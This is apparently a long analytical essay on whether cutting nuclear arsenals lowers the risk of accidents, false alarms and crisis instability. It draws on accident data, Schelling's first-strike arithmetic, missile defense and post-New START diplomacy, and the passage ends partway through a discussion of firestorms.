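Some weapons are less safe than others. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found they could not work out how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or a crash. They singled out four for urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs and the Nike-Hercules and Genie air-defense weapons. Retiring a hundred of those would presumably have improved safety more than retiring a hundred of a safer design.

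The risk also depends on what crews do with the weapons. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, by Reese, found that most of the American aircraft accidents happened while crews were ferrying weapons or flying airborne alert. *Minimum Deterrence Nuclear Numbers and Nuclear Dangers* (2014) cites a Sandia history, according to which 31 of the 32 serious accidents on the official American list had happened by the end of 1968, the year airborne alert ended. It also puts the American stockpile at 28,537 warheads in 1974. That was about nine-tenths of the 1967 peak of about 31,000. Serious accidents had therefore almost stopped before the arsenal shrank much, which is the best evidence that operations matter more than the number of weapons.

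The chance of theft probably depends more on the number of storage sites and convoys than on the number of warheads. Closing a depot gives thieves one fewer target, but taking ten warheads out of a bunker that still holds ninety does little to reduce the risk. Dismantling a warhead also means moving it, and leaves plutonium or enriched uranium that somebody has to guard.

*The Nuclear Seduction* acknowledges that smaller arsenals may reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorized launch, but argues that the arms agreements then under discussion would otherwise do little to prevent nuclear war. Cuts reduce the risk of unauthorized launch only if they leave fewer crews in control of armed missiles. If a navy halves the warheads on each submarine's missiles, for example, it still has the same number of crews at sea.

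### A small force with many mishaps

Britain has never had more than about 500 warheads, so its record is a useful test of whether smaller arsenals have fewer accidents. The 2014 follow-up combined an official list of British accidents and lesser incidents with a list by the researcher Shaun Gregory, and compared the totals with American figures.

| Decade | British warheads | British accidents and incidents | British rate per 1,000 warheads | American rate per 1,000 warheads |
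|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 105–306 | 10 | 4.84 | 0.20 |
| 1970s | 375–500 | 7 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| 1980s | 350–500 | 14 | 3.75 | 0.12 |

If accidents rose in proportion to warheads, the rate per 1,000 warheads would be the same for every force. The follow-up is therefore wrong to argue that a smaller force should have a proportionally lower rate if advocates of small arsenals were right. The British rate was between 8 and 31 times the American one, so accidents did not rise in proportion to warheads, but this does not show that size is irrelevant. In the 1960s the United States had about five accidents and incidents a year and Britain had one. The American arsenal was roughly a hundred times as large, so accidents rose with size, but much more slowly.

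Cutting a large arsenal may remove mostly the weapons least likely to be involved in an accident, because a very large force keeps many of its warheads in storage, where little happens to them. Even a small force still needs convoys, cranes, loading docks and patrols.

Differences in record-keeping may also explain some of the gap between the two countries. The British list includes a Land Rover that backed into a weapons carrier, several brake failures, and a foreign vessel that bumped into a moored British one in Hong Kong. The Ministry of Defence says no British accident has released radioactive material. Because the list consists mostly of traffic mishaps, the number of accidents on it is weak evidence about the chance of a nuclear explosion.

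The follow-up suggests that cuts might even cause accidents by making nuclear work seem unimportant. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country by mistake. A task force led by Schlesinger blamed Air Force leaders for devaluing the nuclear mission after the Cold War, and observed that the nuclear force had not become proportionally simpler as it lost warheads. In 2014, after missile officers cheated on proficiency tests, the Air Force secretary reported that crews thought neither the country nor their service valued their work.

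These inquiries are good evidence that neglect is dangerous but much weaker evidence against cuts, because a government can reduce its arsenal and still pay for training and supervision. The Council for Livable World's *How Low Can We Go?* (2014) argues that a smaller arsenal would reduce the danger that American weapons pose to Americans. It quotes Lieutenant General James Kowalski, a commander of the Air Force's nuclear forces, as saying the greatest risk to his force was "doing something stupid". Kowalski was worried about conduct, which can improve or worsen whatever the size of the arsenal.

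### False alarms and the missing term

A failed chip or a misread satellite signal is no less likely because a country has scrapped some warheads. The fault-tree model by Barrett and colleagues has no term for arsenal size. If both countries halved their forces and every input stayed the same, its estimate of the risk would not move. This follows from the way the model is built, so it is not evidence that numbers are irrelevant. A cut could still change the result through four of the inputs:

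- **The rate of alarms.** Many of NORAD's calls followed real Soviet launches. A country with fewer missiles would probably hold fewer tests and training launches, and so give the other side's officers fewer tracks to assess.
- **The kind of missile an alarm seems to show.** If the United States had no silo-based missiles, Russian officers could dismiss any report of a launch from an American silo. The gain would be small in this model, where most of the danger in a crisis comes from apparent submarine attacks.
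- **The chance of a crisis.** If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the risk is roughly proportional to how often crises occur. A treaty that halved their frequency would therefore halve the risk.
- **The chance that leaders launch.** A president whose weapons are mostly safe at sea can afford to wait, while one who expects to lose them may not. A cut could raise or lower this probability, depending on which weapons it removed.

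Costlow doubts that treaties make crises less common. Washington and Moscow signed their first two strategic arms agreements in 1972, and both put nuclear forces on alert the next year during the Arab-Israeli war. They signed New START in 2010, and within five years the top two American military officers were calling Russia the greatest threat to the United States. These two cases show that agreed limits do not guarantee calm, though they cannot show what would have happened without the treaties.

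### Models that connect weapons to war

In *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System*, Bereanu (1983) modeled how an arms race could lead to accidental war. In the model, two rival arsenals evolve into what is effectively a single stockpile that can set itself off at random. The trigger is an error in early-warning software, and Bereanu thought such errors impossible to eliminate. Faster missiles, or missiles based closer to their targets, sharply increase the probability of self-activation. Bereanu derived conditions under which a continuing arms race makes self-activation certain, and proposed a way to minimize the probability by reducing both arsenals.

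How much cuts would help depends on whether missiles fail independently or together. Suppose a country has 1,000 armed missiles, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance a year of launching by mistake. The combined risk is about 0.1 percent a year, and halving the number of missiles halves it. If a fault in the warning network could also set off the whole force, with a chance of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is about 0.2 percent with 1,000 missiles and 0.15 percent with 500. Halving the force then removes only a quarter of the risk.

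Software errors in a warning system belong in the second category, because one network serves every missile. Treating weapons as independent is therefore a poor assumption for the danger Bereanu described. The parts of the model about speed and distance are more convincing, and they favor removing the fastest and closest weapons over reducing the total number. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research's *De-alerting Russian and US nuclear weapons* similarly attributes the growing risk of accidental launch to sophisticated weapons and the constant effort to make them readier for combat.

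In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) modeled a missile war between two countries. They showed that an arms race could lead to peace and a disarming race to war, depending on how many weapons each side had at the start and at the end, because these numbers affect the incentives to strike first. Their model is about governments that choose war, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a bomber will crash or a computer will fail.

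In *Arms Races and War Initiation*, Mayer (1986) objected that the result rested on questionable assumptions about when a government would attack, what would deter it and what a nuclear war would be like. Under other assumptions, mutual cuts to moderate levels need not make war more likely and may make it less likely. The dispute leaves open whether cuts make even deliberate war more or less likely.

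In a later paper, *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), Brito and Intriligator considered whether more nuclear-armed states would make deliberate war more likely. They pointed out that the answer depends on how much each state's own risk changes, not only on whether it rises or falls. The effect of arsenal cuts on accidents likewise depends on how much the risk per weapon changes. If a country halves its arsenal but neglect raises the accident risk of each remaining weapon by half, the total risk still falls by a quarter. If the risk per weapon more than doubles, the total rises.

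### Alerts and arsenals, decade by decade

Costlow's own test used historical data to compare the number of nuclear crises with the average size of the American arsenal. He counted a crisis whenever a country put some of its strategic forces on higher alert in response to growing tension.

| Decade | American alerts | Average American arsenal | Soviet alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s (from 1945) | 2 | 49 | 0 |
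| 1950s | 4 | 3,500 | 0 |
| 1960s | 4 | 27,000 | 4 |
| 1970s | 1 | 26,000 | 1 |
| 1980s | 0 | 23,000 | 1 |

The Soviet arsenal grew from 1,627 warheads in 1960 to 10,671 in 1969 and about 40,000 in 1986, so most Soviet alerts also came when the arsenal was comparatively small. Costlow writes that the data cover too many decades and weapons to dismiss as statistically insignificant.

Each decade provides only one data point, even a decade with 27,000 warheads. Across the five decades, the correlation between the size of the American arsenal and the number of American alerts is about −0.3. With so few points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to +0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

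The table does rule out a simple proportional relationship between crises and warheads. Its first row covers only five years, so American forces went on alert at the same rate in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, about once every two and a half years, while the average arsenal grew more than 500-fold.

Alerts are also a poor measure of accident risk, because leaders order them on purpose. Richard Nixon ordered the 1969 alert to push along the Vietnam peace talks. Costlow counts one alert in the 1970s and none in the 1980s, yet the worst American computer alarms came in 1979 and 1980. His count also excludes airborne alert, which was a daily routine, even though it led to the crashes at Palomares and Thule.

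Factors other than arsenal size also changed. Caughley (2025), in *Racing Towards Risk*, notes that American and Soviet leaders improved their communications and crisis management after the Cuban missile crisis. He also reports an observation from South Asia that a nuclear build-up is most dangerous in its early stages. The smallest arsenals in the table belonged to the least experienced governments, and five rows are too few to separate the effect of inexperience from that of size. Caughley finds it intuitive that arms racing raises the risk of accidental detonation, but does not treat that outcome as inevitable.

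India and Pakistan seemed to fit Costlow's argument until 2025. The 2014 follow-up lists seven crises between them from 1986 to 2008, and the most serious came when their arsenals were very small. Each had about eight warheads during the Kargil fighting of 1999, and they had 23 and 26 at the end of the 2001–2002 standoff. Their arsenals then grew several times larger, and the only crises of the next decade followed two terrorist attacks on Mumbai, after which India held back. But the two countries fought again in May 2025, with far larger stockpiles than in 1999, so larger arsenals had not brought lasting calm either.

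In RealClearWire's *Is Man or Machine the Greater Nuclear Danger?* (2025), Costlow and Kyle Balzer argue that the number of accidents depended mainly on handling procedures and the number of crises mainly on politics. This fits most of the evidence. They then conclude that the United States can safely ignore warnings that building more weapons than planned is dangerous. This conclusion does not follow, because new weapons need crews, convoys and storage, and a weak correlation between arsenal size and accidents during the Cold War does not show that these are free of risk.

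### The dispute over silo missiles

If procedures and readiness matter most, which weapons a country cuts should matter more than how many. The United States has 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement and about 400 missiles in silos. If each missile carries one warhead, scrapping every retired warhead would eliminate over three times as many weapons as removing the silo missiles, but it would not reduce the risk of a mistaken launch.

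The argument for retiring silo missiles is that leaders are under pressure to launch them early. An attacker knows where the silos are, so a president who waits for proof of an attack may lose the missiles in them. The Future of Life Institute argues that having these missiles on alert in a crisis raises the risk of a mistaken launch and has no benefit. It urged President Obama to take them off alert and give up the option of launching on warning. Retiring them would go further, because nobody could then put them back on alert in a crisis.

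Scouras argues that deterrence depends on the number of warheads that would arrive in a retaliatory strike, after subtracting those that are off alert, destroyed, faulty or intercepted. This number helps show what the country would lose. He also thinks planners should not count on launching on warning, because nobody knows what a president would do. If the president rides out the attack, most silo missiles may never be launched, so they add much less to the number of warheads that arrive than their share of the arsenal suggests.

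Supporters of the silos reply that the missiles are useful even if they are never launched. An attacker who wanted to destroy all 450 or so American silos would probably aim two warheads at each. That would take about 900 warheads, roughly half of those Russia has on missiles or at bomber bases. Without the silos, the main fixed targets would be a handful of bomber and submarine bases, which an attacker could destroy with far fewer weapons.

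This reply is serious, but it does not require missiles that can launch within minutes. A silo absorbs an attacker's warheads whether or not the missile inside is on alert. Prompt launch adds some deterrence, because the attacker must worry that the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive. This extra deterrence is hard to separate from the accident risk, because both depend on a president being willing to act on a warning. Its value depends largely on confidence in the submarines, because the silos add a good deal only if the submarines might not survive or receive their orders.

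Retiring the silo missiles would not remove the pressure that most worried Blair, which came from the vulnerability of the command system. A president with only submarines and bombers would still have to worry that an attack might stop orders from reaching them.

### What the cuts after 1986 show

The world's stockpile had fallen 84 percent from its 1986 peak by the time the 2014 follow-up appeared. The follow-up argues that accidents and crises did not decline with it, and treats this as further evidence that the number of weapons does not matter. The comparison is almost useless for serious accidents, because the last one on the American list was in 1980, six years before the cuts began, so the count was already zero and could not fall. The data on lesser incidents are too thin, since there is no comprehensive British list after 1991.

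Weapons may have become even safer after 1980. From 1969 to 1980, the United States had one serious accident in 12 years. If that rate had continued, there would have been about four more by 2026, and the chance of having none would have been around 2 percent. This estimate is fragile because it is based on a single accident, and the cuts were only one of several improvements. Engineers also introduced explosives that do not go off in a fire or on impact, and added electrical links designed to fail safely. In 1991, Washington and Moscow took many weapons off high alert as they began to reduce their forces, so nobody can tell how much of any gain came from having fewer weapons and how much from handling them less.

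False alarm rates before and after the cuts cannot be compared, because NORAD's published figures stop just before the cuts started. The best-known false alarm since then, over a Norwegian rocket in 1995, came after nearly a decade of reductions. It happened because a launch notice did not reach the people who needed it, which can happen with an arsenal of any size.

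## Could smaller arsenals make a crisis more dangerous?

A cut that leaves a country's remaining weapons more vulnerable to attack puts more pressure on its president to launch on a doubtful warning. Such a cut could therefore reduce the number of accidents but still raise the risk that a false alarm starts a war.

In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling saw a serious conflict between wanting fewer weapons "in the interest of fewer accidents" and needing a force large and secure enough that nobody would have to use it in haste. A small or exposed force makes its owner jumpy, and the enemy, knowing this, becomes jumpy too. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reproduces the passage.

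### Why vulnerability makes a false alarm more believable

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is near. It depends on incentives, which may not follow the number of weapons. Schelling (2005) argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, that whether an arms agreement makes war less likely has little to do with whether it calls for more weapons or fewer. Missile submarines might make a crisis more stable because they can survive an attack, or less stable because they can get close to an enemy and fire without warning. Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this approach in a 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated arms control as military cooperation between enemies.

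When both sides have vulnerable forces, each knows that the other would gain by striking first, so an attack seems more likely even before any warning arrives. Suppose a warning is 100 times as likely to appear during an attack as when there is none. If officers had put the chance of an attack at 0.01 percent, the warning raises their estimate to about 1 percent, but if they had put it at 1 percent, their estimate rises to about 50 percent.

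Vulnerability also makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose a president thinks that starting a war by mistake would be nine times as bad as waiting while a real attack destroyed part of the force. Launching then makes sense only if the warning is more than 90 percent likely to be real. If the force becomes more exposed, so that waiting during a real attack would be three times as bad as before, the threshold falls to 75 percent. No president could measure these quantities in a crisis, but greater vulnerability lowers the threshold whatever the exact figures.

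### The same hundred warheads, arranged differently

The advantage of striking first depends heavily on how each side divides its warheads among its missiles. Suppose two countries each have 100 warheads, all on missiles in silos, and each attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target silo.

If each country has ten missiles with ten warheads apiece, the attacker can aim two warheads at each enemy silo by firing two missiles, leaving it with eight. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, chance of surviving both warheads, so the victim keeps 0.4 missiles on average and has a 66 percent chance of keeping none.

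If each country instead has 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, the attacker uses up a missile with every shot. Firing all 100 leaves the victim with 20 missiles on average and the attacker with none.

| Each side's force | Warheads the attacker fires | Warheads the victim has left, on average | Warheads the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles with 10 warheads each | 20 | 4 | 80 |
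| 100 missiles with 1 warhead each | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 100 missiles with 1 warhead each | 100 | 20 | 0 |

With single-warhead missiles, the attacker ends up with fewer weapons than the victim, however many it fires. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* likewise says that before multiple-warhead missiles, a surprise attack would have required a vast numerical advantage. This is the case for limiting the number of warheads on each missile, even if the total stays the same.

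Larger arsenals are still harder to destroy completely. If both countries had 100 ten-warhead missiles instead of ten, the attacker could again expect to destroy all but 4 percent of the victim's force by firing a fifth of its own. But that 4 percent would now be four missiles with 40 warheads, and the chance of destroying every missile would fall from 66 to about 2 percent.

Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, did a similar calculation. He supposed that a country needed 100 missiles left after an attack to be sure of deterring it, and that each attacking missile had a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Against a force of 200, the attacker would need just over 200 missiles to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400 it would need more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. An attack would therefore be just about feasible if both sides had 200 missiles, but if both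 had 800, the attacker would have only a third of the missiles it needed.

This result depends on the assumption that deterrence takes 100 surviving missiles. If ten were enough, an attacker would need about 880 missiles to defeat a force of 200, and the smaller force would look fairly safe. Much of the argument about small arsenals is about how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack, and calculations like this can't determine that number.

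The arithmetic also makes an attack look easier than it would be, because it assumes that the victim doesn't launch before the warheads arrive, that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, and that the attacker knows the odds, though no government has tried such a strike. Even one surviving missile with ten warheads could destroy several cities. In a calm period, a sane leader would hardly start a nuclear war just to be left with 80 warheads to the enemy's four. The danger arises when leaders already think war is coming and see striking first as the less terrible option.

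The more stable arrangement makes accidents more likely because crews have 100 armed missiles to maintain instead of ten, and a mistake like the dropped socket at Damascus could happen at any of them.

### Hidden bombs and rearmament races

When arsenals are small, a little cheating could matter a lot. Twenty hidden warheads would add 2 percent to a declared force of 1,000 but 40 percent to a force of 50. Schelling warned in a 1960 essay that arms races might therefore become more violent when they start from a low level, and that two nearly disarmed countries might worry more about small advantages.

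Schelling (2009) extended the argument to complete disarmament, after former American statesmen and President Obama had revived the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, he asked why anyone should expect such a world to be safer. Countries that had given up their bombs would still know how to build them. A government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a kitchen freezer, he wrote, and a responsible government would feel obliged to keep some in case its rivals had done the same.

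If a major war then seemed likely, every former nuclear power would race to rebuild its weapons. Schelling thought the first to succeed might use its first bombs on the enemy's laboratories, stores of nuclear material or leaders, or might threaten to attack unless the enemy let inspectors in to dismantle its program. He concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," because governments would prepare by keeping mobilization plans on high alert and listing foreign facilities to destroy.

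*Arms and Influence* argues that in a race to rearm, the gap between the two countries' rearmament times could be decisive. A country that expected to be first to have a few dozen megatons would also expect to dominate its opponent. It might not need a nuclear weapon to win the race, since saboteurs or ordinary explosives could wreck the other side's facilities.

In a world without nuclear weapons, a computer fault could not lead to a nuclear launch. The equivalent danger would be a mistaken intelligence report that a rival was secretly building a bomb, like the reports about Iraqi weapons before the American invasion of 2003. Leaders would usually have days or weeks to check such a report, rather than minutes. The extra time would help, but it would not guarantee the right answer, since the American government had months to check the reports about Iraq and still got it wrong.

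Schelling's essay is about a world without nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence against having fewer of them. He wrote that drastic reductions made sense and might need no extensive analysis. He also suggested that countries in a rearmament race might agree to build small deterrent forces under inspection, which implies he thought a low number could be safer than zero. He saw no arms race in sight among the existing nuclear powers, but that view is now out of date.

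Schelling listed the political scientist Charles Glaser among the few writers who had openly questioned the goal of abolition. Glaser's essay "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited" appeared in *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus*, a 2008 book edited by Michael May. Someone can have doubts about very low numbers without wanting more weapons. According to Glaser's *Articles, Essays, & Columns*, he, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in 2023 that the existing American arsenal could deter both China and Russia without additional missiles.

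Smaller arsenals would make a crisis more dangerous mainly if they were also more vulnerable, and some opponents of deep cuts assume that a small force must be. Hudson Institute's *Twelve nonissues and twelve almost nonissues* warns that implausible ways for nuclear war to begin could become plausible if the American and Soviet arsenals became "very small, less intimidating, and probably more vulnerable." But vulnerability also depends on how the weapons are based. Twenty hidden warheads would be a serious threat to a country with ten silos, but they would do little against submarines that nobody could find.

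Inspections can also limit how much a country hides. But silos and submarines are easier to count than stored warheads are to find, so a treaty with very low limits would require much more intrusive inspections than one with high limits. *Assessing the Impact of Low Nuclear Numbers on Strategic Stability* (Moltz, 2013) summarizes regional studies by six specialists that discuss this and other obstacles. One of the specialists, Nikolai Sokov, doubted that Russia would accept strict verification, because it lacked confidence in its conventional forces.

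### How few would be enough?

Advocates of *minimum deterrence* think a country needs only enough surviving weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in return. They reject the idea that it must match the other side's total or be able to destroy its missiles. Their numbers vary:

- Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub argued in 2010 that the United States could manage with 311 deployed weapons.
- Acton set the level at 500 and judged the prospects for deterrence there "generally good".
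- In the mid-1990s Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, also thought 500 would be sufficient.

*Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017), which sums up a Cornell University project on how to get to low numbers safely, starts from 500 deployed weapons each for the United States and Russia. Reppy and Kelleher thought this level would leave both countries able to destroy each other and still well ahead of everyone else. They also mention a 2004 poll, taken when the United States had about 8,500 warheads, in which the median American guessed it had 200 and thought this more than enough.

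Moltz objects that many of these arguments rely on theorists from the 1940s, who were thinking about two nuclear powers rather than nine. He also faults Acton for leaving out countries with fewer than 500 weapons and for assuming that America's allies would accept the cuts. These are fair criticisms of the politics, but they don't show that 500 weapons would fail to deter Russia, and Moltz concedes that Acton may be right on that point.

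Whether a minimum force is safe depends mostly on where its weapons are. Reppy and Kelleher recall that during the 1980s Americans argued fiercely about the vulnerability of their silo missiles but barely mentioned their submarines, which could have guaranteed retaliation on their own. If a country with 100 warheads keeps 40 on submarines that an enemy cannot find, even a strike that destroys all its silos leaves those 40 available for retaliation.

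The fewer submarines a country has at sea, the more likely an enemy is to be able to destroy them all. Suppose an enemy has a 10 percent chance of finding and sinking any one submarine, and the chances are independent. It would have a one in ten chance of destroying the whole force at sea if there were one submarine, but only a one in a thousand chance if there were three. A navy that needs to cut warheads should therefore remove some from each submarine before it retires any submarines. But that kind of cut does little to reduce the chance of an unauthorized launch, so, as with single-warhead missiles, the best cut for crisis stability is not the best one for preventing accidents.

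### Better aim and better tracking

New technology can make a force more vulnerable even if its size stays the same. Schelling noted in 1960 that analysts once expected missiles in underground sites to be hard to destroy, but changed their minds as accuracy improved. In the single-warhead example, raising the chance of destroying a silo from 80 to 95 percent reduces the average number of survivors from 20 to five. A force of 1,000 would still have 50 left, so better accuracy is a greater threat to small arsenals.

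A mobile missile avoids this problem as long as the attacker doesn't know where it is. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and a warhead aimed at the right place destroys its target 80 percent of the time. If the attacker can locate half of them when it strikes, 60 survive on average. If it can locate nine-tenths, only 28 survive. Silos never move, so the attacker could gain the same advantage against them just by improving its aim.

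80,000 Hours' *Why you might not want to work on nuclear disarmament* lists advances in artificial intelligence, space weapons and cyberattacks among the things that might make a first strike tempting again. It points out that a country expecting to lose its deterrent to such an innovation could have a reason to strike before that happens. This could be true even if the innovation, such as a new tracking system, didn't work, as long as the country's leaders believed it did.

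A breakthrough that exposed every submarine or every mobile launcher at once would also defeat the usual remedy of spreading weapons out. Keeping several kinds of force gives some protection, because a new way to find submarines would not help find mobile launchers. This is harder with 100 warheads than with 1,000, since each kind needs its own bases, crews and communications.

### Missile defense and Golden Dome

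A missile defense that could not stop a full attack might still stop much of a weakened retaliation. Suppose a country can intercept 15 incoming warheads. If its rival fires 100 single-warhead missiles first, 85 get through. If the country strikes first and leaves its rival with 20 missiles, only five get through. The defense blocks 15 percent of a first strike but 75 percent of a retaliation, so it increases the advantage of striking first. Against a rival with 1,000 missiles, of which 200 would survive an attack, the same defense would make little difference.

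Schelling saw in the 1960s that missile defenses could make a crisis either safer or more dangerous. In the extracts on Isegoria, he says the result depends on whether the defenses protect missiles or cities, and on how much better they work against a force that a surprise attack has already disrupted. Interceptors around silos help those missiles survive, which makes it safer to wait, while interceptors around cities reduce the damage the other side could do in return.

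George Lewis, whose work Reppy and Kelleher describe, argued that once arsenals fall below what governments believe missile defenses can handle, further cuts threaten each side's ability to retaliate, and countries will want to build more warheads instead. He expected the largest powers to reach this point at about 500 weapons unless governments limit the spread of defenses.

The Golden Dome program, which President Trump ordered in 2025, could raise that threshold. Earlier American defenses against long-range missiles were meant mainly to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Golden Dome is meant to protect the whole country, including from attacks by Russia and China. Its plans include interceptors in orbit, although in 2013 Christopher Twomey, who wrote the study of China that Moltz summarizes, suggested that the United States might encourage Chinese restraint by keeping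 missile defenses out of space.

Nobody knows how well Golden Dome will work, and that uncertainty may not reassure Russia and China. Their planners have to decide now how many warheads they will need in ten or twenty years, so they have reason to assume the defense will work well, while a cautious American president has reason to assume it won't. The United States could then face more warheads without being any more willing to wait out an alarm.

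### Allies and rivals in four regions

The studies Moltz summarizes found that the effect of American cuts would vary widely by region. European and East Asian allies rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. David Yost thought a small arsenal could push Washington toward threatening Russian cities rather than military targets. Russia might doubt that an American president would carry out such a threat to protect an ally. Yost also saw a risk that cuts would push governments toward launch on warning.

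Two-thirds of South Koreans already supported acquiring nuclear weapons in 2013. If American cuts led Seoul to build them, its new arsenal would be small, probably vulnerable, and a few minutes' flight from North Korea. Wade Huntley, who studied Japan and South Korea, thought close consultation and a continued American military presence could prevent this, because both allies cared more about the American commitment than about the number of warheads.

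James Russell expected American cuts to cause little reaction in the Middle East, where American security promises rested on conventional forces. Paul Kapur expected little reaction in South Asia, since India and Pakistan arm against each other and India also arms against China. But he warned that India might expand its arsenal if it saw the cuts as the start of a wider American withdrawal.

Twomey found that China had been comfortable with a small arsenal since the 1960s and had never tried to match the American total. Its officials worried more about missile defenses, precise conventional weapons and American advantages in space. Conventional missiles accurate enough to destroy silos would let the United States attack China's nuclear force without using nuclear weapons, so cutting American warheads would not remove that fear. Twomey concluded that American cuts were unlikely to persuade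 Beijing to cut, and that as long as the United States dominated in conventional weapons, Chinese leaders would see reducing their own arsenal as destabilizing.

This description is now partly out of date. In 2017 Reppy and Kelleher put every nuclear arsenal outside the United States, Russia and North Korea at between 100 and 300 weapons. China now has about 620. Fear of a disarming strike or a wish for the status and bargaining power of a larger force could explain the growth, but the number of weapons alone doesn't show which.

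The growth of China's arsenal may have mixed effects on crisis stability. By Schelling's arithmetic, a larger force is harder to destroy, so China's leaders should be better able to wait out an alarm. But China has put many of its new missiles in silos, and if it also prepares to launch them on warning, it gives up some of that advantage. Its larger force also gives American planners a reason to ask for more warheads.

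### Cuts by one, two or three countries

The effect of a reduction depends heavily on which countries take part. Suppose countries A, B and C each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The table shows how many of A's missiles would survive, on average, if an attacker fired all its missiles.

| Reduction | Attack by B | Attack by C | Joint attack by B and C |
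|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| A alone cuts to 50 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| A and B cut to 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| All three cut to 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

A unilateral cut leaves A far more exposed, because B and C can now aim two warheads at each silo. A bilateral cut restores some safety against B but none against C. Even the three-way cut halves the number of weapons that survive. A joint attack seems unlikely, but US military planners worry about facing Russia and China together, and Russia has its own concerns about China. Sokov thought those concerns, along with missile defense and Russia's weaker conventional forces, made Russia unlikely to go below 1,000 strategic weapons.

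If A also kept 20 warheads safe at sea, at least 20 would survive in every row. A country with secure submarines can therefore make a unilateral cut that would be reckless for one relying on silos. Politicians may still refuse to make it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that leaders of nuclear-armed states believe unilateral disarmament would destroy them politically, and that they fear a rival might use new technology to win a war or bring down their government.

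New START, which set the last bilateral limits on the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without the treaty's inspections or definitions, but Trump turned this down. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months while the two sides talked. By December no negotiations had begun.

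Either country could now add warheads without building new missiles. According to Lewis and Stein, the United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines to comply with the treaty, apparently reversibly. Submarines could also return to sea with more warheads on each missile, and Russia would be unable to count them.

Putting more warheads on submarines would do little to tempt Russia to strike first, because it would not make the submarines easier to find. But it would give the United States more weapons to aim at Russian silos. Without inspections, Russian officers would have to guess how many warheads the submarines carried, and in a crisis they would have good reason to guess high. Putting more warheads on silo missiles would be worse for crisis stability, because each silo would become a more valuable target.

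The first three-way attempt came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. Their declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cuts. Trump spoke of exploring arms reductions. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

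The Arms Control Association says the same three countries have held formal talks on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. Talks about risks could still help with false alarms, for example by improving launch notifications, even if they never addressed the size of arsenals.

China has consistently rejected joint reductions with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. This objection is partly self-serving, since it also protects a force that is growing quickly, but it has some merit. If all three countries halved their stockpiles, China would have about 310 warheads, while the United States and Russia would each have around 2,000. Equal percentage cuts are a poor place to start because they would make China easier to disarm and leave its rivals with plenty of weapons to do it.

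The Arms Control Association proposes instead that the five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers, while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. The warhead pledge addresses the most dangerous feature of the ten-missile example, that each missile can destroy several others. But without inspectors, nobody could tell whether a missile carried one warhead or several. A freeze would also hold China to about a sixth of the American stockpile while the United States went ahead with Golden Dome, so China would probably want limits on missile defense in return.

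## Would fewer weapons limit the harm if a war began?

Arms cuts could save many lives by making a nuclear war smaller, even if they did not change the chance of one. The size of an arsenal can affect both the chance that a war begins and the chance that a war, once begun, becomes a global catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance of such a catastrophe, so a cut that raises one can still be worthwhile if it lowers the other by a larger factor.

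People define a global catastrophe in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about more than 10 million deaths, which a few dozen Hiroshima-sized bombs on crowded cities might cause. A stricter definition is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people. It fits this question better because explosions alone would probably not kill that many people, and a war that did would affect countries far beyond those fighting it. Nuclear war appears unlikely to cause human extinction directly, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review.

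### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion releases heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat arrives first, burning people and igniting materials kilometers away. The shock wave then knocks down buildings and starts more fires, for instance by breaking gas lines. An explosion near the ground also throws up debris, some of which falls back within a day as highly radioactive fallout. These effects mostly kill people in or near the target countries, but smoke from the fires could affect the whole world in four steps:

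1. **Fires merge.** Many separate fires can join into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, lists the usual criteria, which come from the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometers must burn, with half the buildings alight at once, light winds and at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimeter. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven ground.
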